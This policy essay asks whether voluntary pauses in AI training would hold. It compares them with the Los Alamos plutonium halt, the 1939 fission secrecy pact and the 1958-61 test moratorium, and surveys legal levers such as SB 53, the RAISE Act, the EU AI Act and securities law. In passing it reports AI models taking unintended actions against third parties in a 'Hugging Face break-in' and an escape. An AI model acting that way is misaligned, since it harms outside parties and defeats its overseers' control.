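Putting too much plutonium too close together can start an uncontrolled chain reaction, called a criticality accident, and release a lethal burst of radiation. In August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos laid eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. A supervisor returned from lunch and had them moved apart. Almost all the engineers responsible for preventing such accidents then resigned, frustrated by sloppy work and by managers they thought cared more about profit than safety, according to *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Center for Public Integrity. By June 2013 the laboratory had only two such engineers and estimated that it needed about 25.

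Outsiders did most to bring about the halt. A group of federal experts raised concerns about the shrinking staff in 2012 and again in March 2013. In May, staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2013) found "significant non-compliances" with the department's requirements. Four federal experts then took their concerns to Neile Miller, the acting head of the NNSA. She phoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended that he shut down the plutonium operations at once. She recalled in the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) that he was "reluctant" because he had thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working. He ordered the halt within a day.

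The official papers of the time leave out that phone call. The board's resident inspectors, Davis and Verhaagen (2013), wrote in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013* that the director paused work in response to recent reviews. Miller's account gives only one side of the conversation, and McMillan declined to be interviewed, but the NNSA's safety chief at the time also said that McMillan had not grasped how serious the problem was until the agency stepped in. A company's announcement of a pause can also fail to show who wanted it, and that matters for predicting how long the pause will last.

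The laboratory had already closed the same building for a month in September 2007, after inspectors found more plutonium in its vaults than the inventories listed. It told the department that it had set up a board to deal with criticality safety, and it resumed work partly on the strength of that assurance, which nobody had checked. Three years later, department officials could find no record that the board had ever met.

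In 2013 the conditions were stricter. Held (2013), Miller's successor as acting head, told the safety board that the pause would last until the NNSA was "fully satisfied". Laboratory managers cleared work one procedure at a time, after checking that the written instructions were correct and that workers could find and follow them. Operations with large amounts of plutonium, or with plutonium in solution, also needed an independent check. Much of the first work to resume had lower limits on how much plutonium could be in one place.

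Jacobson (2014) reported in *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4 Work* that about two-thirds of the work had resumed after a year, but there was no clear timetable for the rest. The resumed work included storage, packaging and measurement. Casting and machining plutonium, which the laboratory needed to make weapon cores, still required formal readiness assessments, according to a letter from the National Nuclear Security Administration (2014). For the riskiest steps, a federal team had to confirm the contractor's own assessment. The Secretary of Energy also had a separate office review the restart while the federal teams were working.

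The U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Enterprise Assessments Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2016) judged the resumed work safe, but found that managers had sharply cut the resources for keeping up the improvements in that work while they pushed to restart the remaining operations. A company that moves its safety engineers from a repaired system to the next one in the queue also risks losing the improvements it has made.

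McMillan had told staff that a pause of less than a year would not significantly affect what the laboratory had to deliver. In June 2016 the restart was only in its "final stages" (Tabirian 2016, *LANL in Final Stages of PF-4 Restart Project*). A year later the laboratory still had not resumed all its plutonium work, although it had publicly declared the building fully restarted. It had missed 29 planned tests of cores from existing warheads. Of the two tests it scheduled in late 2016, one failed and the laboratory cancelled the other.

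Idling the facility cost up to $1.36 million a day in lost productivity, or about $500 million a year, according to an internal estimate from 2013. The total over four years was less than four times that, because much of the work had resumed after one year. A shortage of staff was the main cause of the delay. An engineer needs about a year and a half of training to qualify in criticality safety and up to five years to become proficient, so the length of the halt depended on resignations that had begun two years before it. OpenAI lost several safety leaders in 2026 and might find a long pause hard to end for the same reason.

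### The physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

Early in 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep the first results on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, out of print. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately, so that Nazi Germany would not learn how to start a chain reaction, but he did not ask anyone to stop experimenting.

By the end of March, Szilard had nearly succeeded, according to Weart in *Scientists with a secret*. His colleagues at Columbia had asked their journal to hold back their paper, even though the most eminent of them, Enrico Fermi, disliked secrecy on principle. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, as did two leading British physicists. The plan protected each scientist's claim to a discovery, because journals would receive papers as usual and only delay printing them.

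Only Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris stood in the way of the pact. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement proposed by two refugees. If his team withheld its results while others published, it might lose the credit and therefore the money to develop nuclear power. He also cited an American news report that seemed to show the secret was already out. Szilard explained by cable that the report concerned a different, harmless effect, but Joliot replied that he would publish. The Columbia group then released its papers too.

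Joliot's next article estimated how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. It helped prompt scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy. One refusal defeated the plan because a fact is no longer secret once one team publishes it. A training pause is less fragile in this respect. If one developer continues training, the others can still keep their own models from becoming more dangerous, although they lose ground. But Joliot's mistake could easily recur, since a false report that a rival has resumed training could end a joint pause as effectively as a true one.

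Physicists revived the idea of withholding results in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe, and at first they did so case by case. Columbia withheld Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for use in a reactor. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of.

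In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium without noticing its connection with bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled publication of all American fission research. The government took no part. In April, when Szilard raised secrecy with the official uranium committee, an admiral attending as an observer had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

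Breit's scheme worked better than Szilard's because it relied on a handful of editors rather than a promise from every laboratory. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. The war also helped the scheme. The physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

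In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain were under pressure to follow, partly because the public feared radioactive fallout, but they first wanted to know whether they could detect cheating. On August 21, scientists from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two governments did the same (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). All three held last-minute tests before talks on a treaty began on October 31.

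According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, almost three times as long as Eisenhower had first offered. The governments never agreed on monitoring posts or inspections, so each relied mainly on what it could detect from outside the others' territory. This was enough to identify explosions in the atmosphere but not small underground ones, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The treaty talks also helped sustain the moratorium, because whichever government resumed testing first would take the blame for wrecking them.

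Inspection was the main obstacle to a treaty. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called inspectors spies and later wrote that they would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position". A developer that has fallen behind might refuse outside evaluators for the same reason, even if it were keeping its promise to pause.

Meanwhile, the American military complained that the halt was delaying weapons development, and some officials suspected the Soviet Union of testing in secret, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history. The Soviet military also wanted to resume. On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Moscow announced that it was testing again. It had carried out three tests by September 5, so it must have prepared for them while the moratorium was in force. That day, Kennedy ordered American underground testing to resume.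 The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Better detection would not have saved the moratorium, since the Soviet Union ended it openly. A Soviet negotiator explained afterwards that the United States was ahead and that his country could not let it keep the advantage. A pause that freezes every competitor suits the leader best and gives those behind a reason to leave. Two years later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests because they still could not agree on how to inspect for them. In effect, they made permanent the part of the halt that each could check from a distance. AI training is like an underground test in that outsiders cannot easily detect it.

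### Who could lift these halts

Neither Los Alamos halt was fully voluntary in the sense used for AI companies, because the laboratory could not lift it alone.

| Case | Who could lift the halt | Who bore the cost | Who could notice a breach | Did a competitor gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2004 | The director, with the NNSA's approval for riskier work | The government, apart from a disputed $14.3 million | NNSA staff and resident inspectors | No |
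| Los Alamos, 2013 | Laboratory managers, once the NNSA was satisfied | Mostly the government | NNSA staff and resident inspectors | Not at first |
| Fission papers, 1939 | Any laboratory, by publishing | The physicists, in lost credit | Everyone, once a paper appeared | Joliot feared so |
| Weapons tests, 1958–1961 | Any of the three governments | Each country's weapons program | The other governments, except for small underground tests | The Soviet Union thought the halt favoured the United States |

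The 2004 halt began voluntarily. The director told the NNSA what he intended to do, and the agency at first questioned whether he had the authority, but he could not have restarted the riskier work on his own. In 2013 even the order to stop was only partly the director's. The restraint of 1939 and the test moratorium were fully voluntary, and each ended when one party decided that it was losing by taking part.

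The 2013 halt lasted far longer than the person who ordered it expected. The H5N1 researchers' pause also ran longer than expected once it depended on new funding rules. A developer could therefore do most to convince outsiders that it will stay stopped by giving up sole control over the restart.

### How far this applies to private companies

The financial pressures on a nuclear weapons laboratory are largely a poor guide to those on a commercial company, because the laboratory has one customer, which pays even while work is stopped. The companies that ran American nuclear weapons sites each earned at most $160,000 a day in profit, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture at nuclear weapons*. Even if a halt wiped out that profit, a company that secretly worked through a six-week pause would gain less than $7 million,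 and a one-in-eight chance of losing a year's profit would be enough to deter it. The AI developer in the earlier example stood to gain $600 million. Staying stopped was easy for the contractors, so the length of their halts is weak evidence about whether an AI company would do the same.

Los Alamos is better evidence on whether a company will stop in the first place. By 2013 three private firms and the University of California were running the laboratory for profit, and they could earn bonuses for meeting production deadlines. They had little to lose by stopping, yet they kept working with two safety analysts when they needed 25, and stopped only after an official in Washington phoned. An AI developer with far more at stake has a stronger reason to keep working.

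AI companies stopped some training voluntarily in 2026, as the director of Los Alamos stopped work there in 2004. In most of those cases something had visibly gone wrong. The danger in 2013 had built up slowly, through resignations and outdated paperwork, with no single event that would have given managers a reason to act. That kind of decline is also the hardest for outsiders to see at an AI company, because AI companies have no resident inspectors with the standing of the safety board's.

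Fines did little to make the laboratories follow safety rules. The Energy Department waived or reduced 19 of the 21 major fines it could have imposed on its contractors over ten years, and it dropped a proposed fine of more than half a million dollars for Los Alamos. The NNSA's main leverage over the laboratory was its power to refuse a restart and, eventually, to move the work elsewhere. In 2016 the department decided not to extend the contractors' agreement. *Nuclear Negligence* (Center for Public Integrity, 2018) reports that in May 2018 the department planned to leave Los Alamos only a little over a third of the country's future production of plutonium cores and to move the rest to a site in South Carolina. Seeing even a government laboratory lose work to a competitor, other contractors could conclude that they should fix their safety problems early, or that they should keep quiet about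 them.

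## What can stand in for enforcement

The government could refuse to let Los Alamos restart, and it could move the laboratory's work elsewhere. No public body has that power over an AI developer. Pressure on a developer to keep a pause has to come from its own industry, state and European laws already in force, investors, courts, or fear of a stricter law.

### Self-regulation without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care, partly to head off regulation. Members had to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and transport. But they reported their own progress, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

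Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed roughly 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the federal government. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and industry, and compared how fast members and non-members improved relative to that estimate. Members polluted more than their peers, and once the program began they improved more slowly than non-members.

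Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison does not prove that membership slowed their progress. Firms with the hardest emissions to cut may have joined to shield themselves from criticism. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this self-selection and found that participants' plants polluted about 16% more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-participants.

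Penalties seem to change who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programs in 2003 and found that dirtier firms tended to join unless the association was prepared to expel members. Like Responsible Care, the White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties.

### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to observe how a plant is run, and gives the plant a confidential grade. It has shared the grades at meetings of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has had to face peers who know how it was graded.

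Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why the utilities put up with this. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor, so each utility had a stake in the safety of the worst-run plant. INPO also had help that Responsible Care lacked. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant.

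The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's influence depended on the regulator. INPO had complained to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment, and within weeks its top executives were leaving. INPO knew about the problem first, but its criticism forced a change only after the plant had stopped earning money.

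AI developers, like nuclear utilities, can be harmed by each other's accidents. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That gives each developer a reason to want its rivals' pauses to be real. But AI developers compete for the same customers, so they have more to lose by showing each other their faults than utilities did in 1979, when most had local monopolies. METR, which now has staff inside Anthropic, could do much of what INPO's inspection teams do for the nuclear industry, but no regulator backs it as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs INPO.

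### What California, New York and the EU can punish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It has no rule about when to pause. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

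A developer that ended a pause early would therefore break SB 53 only if its framework required the pause. Anthropic's policy did not require its November delay, and the separate document OpenAI wrote for the statute omits the halt at the Critical threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic likewise prepared one submission for the law and another "for real". The attorney general might argue that the companies' older policies also count as frameworks, since the statute defines the term broadly, but that argument would be new.

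Even a pause rule inside the framework would be easy to escape. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time and gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. Read literally, the law would let a company amend the rule, restart training the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. A judge might not accept an amendment written only to excuse a breach, but nothing in SB 53 forbids one.

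The statute is stricter about lying. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that secretly continued a dangerous run after saying it had stopped would probably break that rule, whatever its framework contained, but a company that openly restarted the run would not.

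In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It argued that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies much of SB 53, including the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, but gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that lawmakers originally set those limits at $10 million and $30 million.

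New York's more useful innovation for pauses may be a new state office that can write further reporting rules, including rules on what developers must disclose after a critical incident. The office could require developers to report the dates they stopped and resumed training. However, the act defines critical incidents by harm, which would exclude most of the events of summer 2026.

The European Union has regulated the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

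The EU AI Act has a Code of Practice on how to comply, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, which is closer to a legal duty to pause than anything in the American state laws. If a signatory restarted a training run after its own assessment had found the risks unacceptable, it would break the Code, and the Commission could consider that when deciding whether the company had broken the law. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, as CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* points out, so a company would have grounds to contest a fine over training alone.

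The law firm CMS calls California's $1 million maximum "hardly a major disincentive". In the earlier hypothetical example, where a week of training was worth $100 million, the developer would earn that back in about 100 minutes. The European maximum would be much higher for Anthropic. The Commission would calculate it as 3% of the company's turnover in the previous year, which was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A fine in 2026 could therefore reach about $138 million. By September 2026 the company's 12-month revenue had grown to $35 billion, and 3% of that is just over $1 billion, the penalty assumed in the earlier example.

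### False statements to investors

Anthropic's October prospectus exposes it to larger claims than SB 53 does. American securities law lets people who bought shares in a public offering recover their losses if the registration document contained an important false statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection companies usually have for forecasts does not apply to an initial public offering.

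Anthropic's IPO filing stated as a fact, not a forecast, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). If the company had been pretraining the model when the filing took effect in November, buyers could sue once the news came out and the price fell. Anthropic raised $81 billion, so a 5% fall would cost those buyers about $4 billion.

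That liability does little to prevent a restart before January. The document had to be true when it took effect, and a later restart would not make it false. Amodei's November 30 essay falls under a general ban on securities fraud, which requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If he meant to wait until January and changed his mind in December, he was not lying when he published the essay. Courts disagree about when a company must correct a statement that was true when made.

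Investors also can't sue until they lose money, and a secret restart would bring the next model sooner, which most of them would welcome. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. The company has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, whether or not it has work for them. Shareholders could therefore accept a six-week delay but revolt against a six-month one.

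Securities law makes a developer's claim that it has paused far more credible than its promise to stay paused. A listed developer could extend this protection by reporting in each quarterly filing whether the pause is still in effect and when any paused run resumed. OpenAI has no listed shares, so it cannot do this yet, but the ban on fraud also covers private sales of stock.

### Lawsuits, insurers and customers

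On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit combines a public nuisance claim with one under a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The business practices law is decades older than SB 53.

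The unfair-practices law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation and also lets a judge issue an injunction. A court could in principle bar OpenAI from running certain tests or training until it had met stated conditions. That would turn a voluntary halt into an enforced one, although a judge might be reluctant to supervise a company's research.

The state can also demand evidence. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, as part of what the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that the company looked forward to providing information. By November, Bonta's office was complaining that OpenAI had not answered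 its detailed questions. A subpoena for a training cluster's records could establish when a run stopped, and no outside evaluator has yet published that information.

People harmed by a model can sue for negligence if they can show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The nonprofit LawAI argues that liability has an advantage over rules here, because it can work even when experts disagree about how likely or serious the harm is. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has to estimate the risk itself. In the earlier inequality, liability raises h, the part of the harm that the developer bears.

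American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was careless, so a developer can pause training without giving its opponents that argument. If it restarts early and a second accident follows, however, its own announcement of the pause would show that it had known of the danger, and a jury would want to know why it had not finished the repair. This liability risk gives managers a reason to document their restart decisions carefully, but only if they think a second accident is likely enough to worry about.

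Insurers could press a developer to maintain a pause, as the nuclear insurer presses badly run plants to improve, but so far they have mostly tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could face lawsuits over harm and that its insurance may be inadequate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company without insurance bears more of the cost of an accident, but it also has no insurer asking about its sandboxes. Large customers could also write a pause into their contracts, but the revenue figures suggest that they mostly pay for the newest model, which rewards the developer that restarts first.

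| Source of the penalty | Largest penalty | An open early restart | A secret restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Covered only if the framework forbids it | Covered if the company misstates how it manages catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | As under SB 53 | Covered if the company misstates its compliance with its framework |
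| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Covered only if the risk is unacceptable, and open to dispute | The same, plus fines for misleading the Commission |
| Securities law | Investors' losses | Not covered if the original plan was sincere | Covered if a false statement misled investors |
| California's unfair-practices law | $2,500 per violation, or an injunction | Unclear | Probably covered if the company misled the public |
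| Negligence | The harm done | Covered only after an accident | Covered only after an accident |

### The bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford considered three federal bills serious. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. Another, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would let a regulator block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Both focus on finished models, so a developer could break a promise to stop training without necessarily violating either.

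The SAFE AI Act comes closest to enforcing a pause. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. But it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Had Congress passed it in December 2026, they would have started in mid-2028.

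None of the three would override stronger state laws. That matters because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety rules.

### Companies that ask for laws

Amodei has asked for binding rules since June 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models with aircraft and proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties, along with a government power to block releases that posed unacceptable risks in four areas, including cybersecurity and loss of control. By the end of November, according to Mathur, he was also asking that companies assess the risks before training a new frontier model and that regulators be able to block internal training or use. With that power, a government could have enforced the summer's halts.

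Between the two essays, Anthropic circulated a much weaker draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches' description of the text, which leaked in October, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. No reported incident of 2026 came close to either threshold. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

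Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He added that the pacing ideas were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is stating what it would accept. According to Lotz, Amodei has since written that a federal law should mainly be a floor and leave states free to go further.

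On the day Amodei published his November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in a post for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They asked every frontier developer to promise to forgo superintelligence rather than lose control of it. They did not specify a threshold, date or enforcement body.

### Do they want protection from competitors?

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks predicted in August that mandatory testing would become a "DMV for AI", with models waiting for approval as drivers wait for a license, and that this would let China win. An established company can pay for evaluators and withstand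 delays more easily than a start-up can.

The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The New Indian Express applies his theory to Amodei's proposals, partly in reply to Trump, who had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Critics who want strict rules share some of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI have not designed. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligence outright and thinks Amodei asks for too little.

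Anthropic has a reasonable reply. The rules Amodei wants would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, and a start-up needs a great deal of money to get there. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, which a firm seeking shelter would normally want, and insists that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they opted into certification by government-authorized private bodies.

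His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor would also hurt Anthropic more than most companies. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of Anthropic's business plan. Still, a wait that binds every company near the frontier would leave their order roughly unchanged, and Anthropic is at or near the front.

The leaked draft is the best evidence for the critics because it shows what the company was willing to ask for in private. But a rule that helps its sponsor can still make pauses believable if it lets someone else keep the sponsor's own training stopped when the sponsor wants to resume. Amodei's November outline would do this if Congress enacted it as he describes it, but the October draft would not.

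### Does the threat of a law hold a pause in place?

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid legislation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that American firms cut their toxic releases more in states with higher membership in conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. In their theory, companies do just enough to make campaigning for a law not worth the effort. That kind of restraint should weaken as soon as the threat does.

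Suppose, using invented figures, that news of a broken pause would raise the chance of a strict statute by five percentage points, and that the statute would cost the developer $20 billion. The expected loss would be $1 billion, a thousand times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. If the statute were certain to pass or certain to fail whatever the developer did, the expected loss from breaking the pause would be zero. The statute would also burden every other frontier developer, but the company that broke its pause would ignore those costs.

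The dates of the 2026 halts support the theory only weakly. OpenAI shut down the models behind the break-in in July, before California announced its formal investigation, and began its second halt in September, more than a week before the subpoena. Embarrassment and the fear of another escape are enough to explain both. The threat of a law may have influenced what the companies said about the halts more than the halts themselves, and it could matter more for a pause that didn't follow an accident, such as Anthropic's.

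Even a company that has asked for regulation can be deterred by the threat of a law it doesn't want. Amodei has not asked for every bill on offer, and he calls a complete stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". A company in his position has reason to fear that a scandal would lead to the ban that Casar and Bernie Sanders propose instead of the law it wants. But Congress might also pass nothing. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic, and a developer that concluded Congress would not act would have one less reason to wait.

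Democrats won the midterm elections in November, so control in Washington is about to shift. Anthropic is due to decide in January whether to start pretraining. The new Congress will have just convened, and it will still be unclear whether the bills will pass. Breaking its promise then would do the company more political damage than breaking it after Congress had passed a law or given up.
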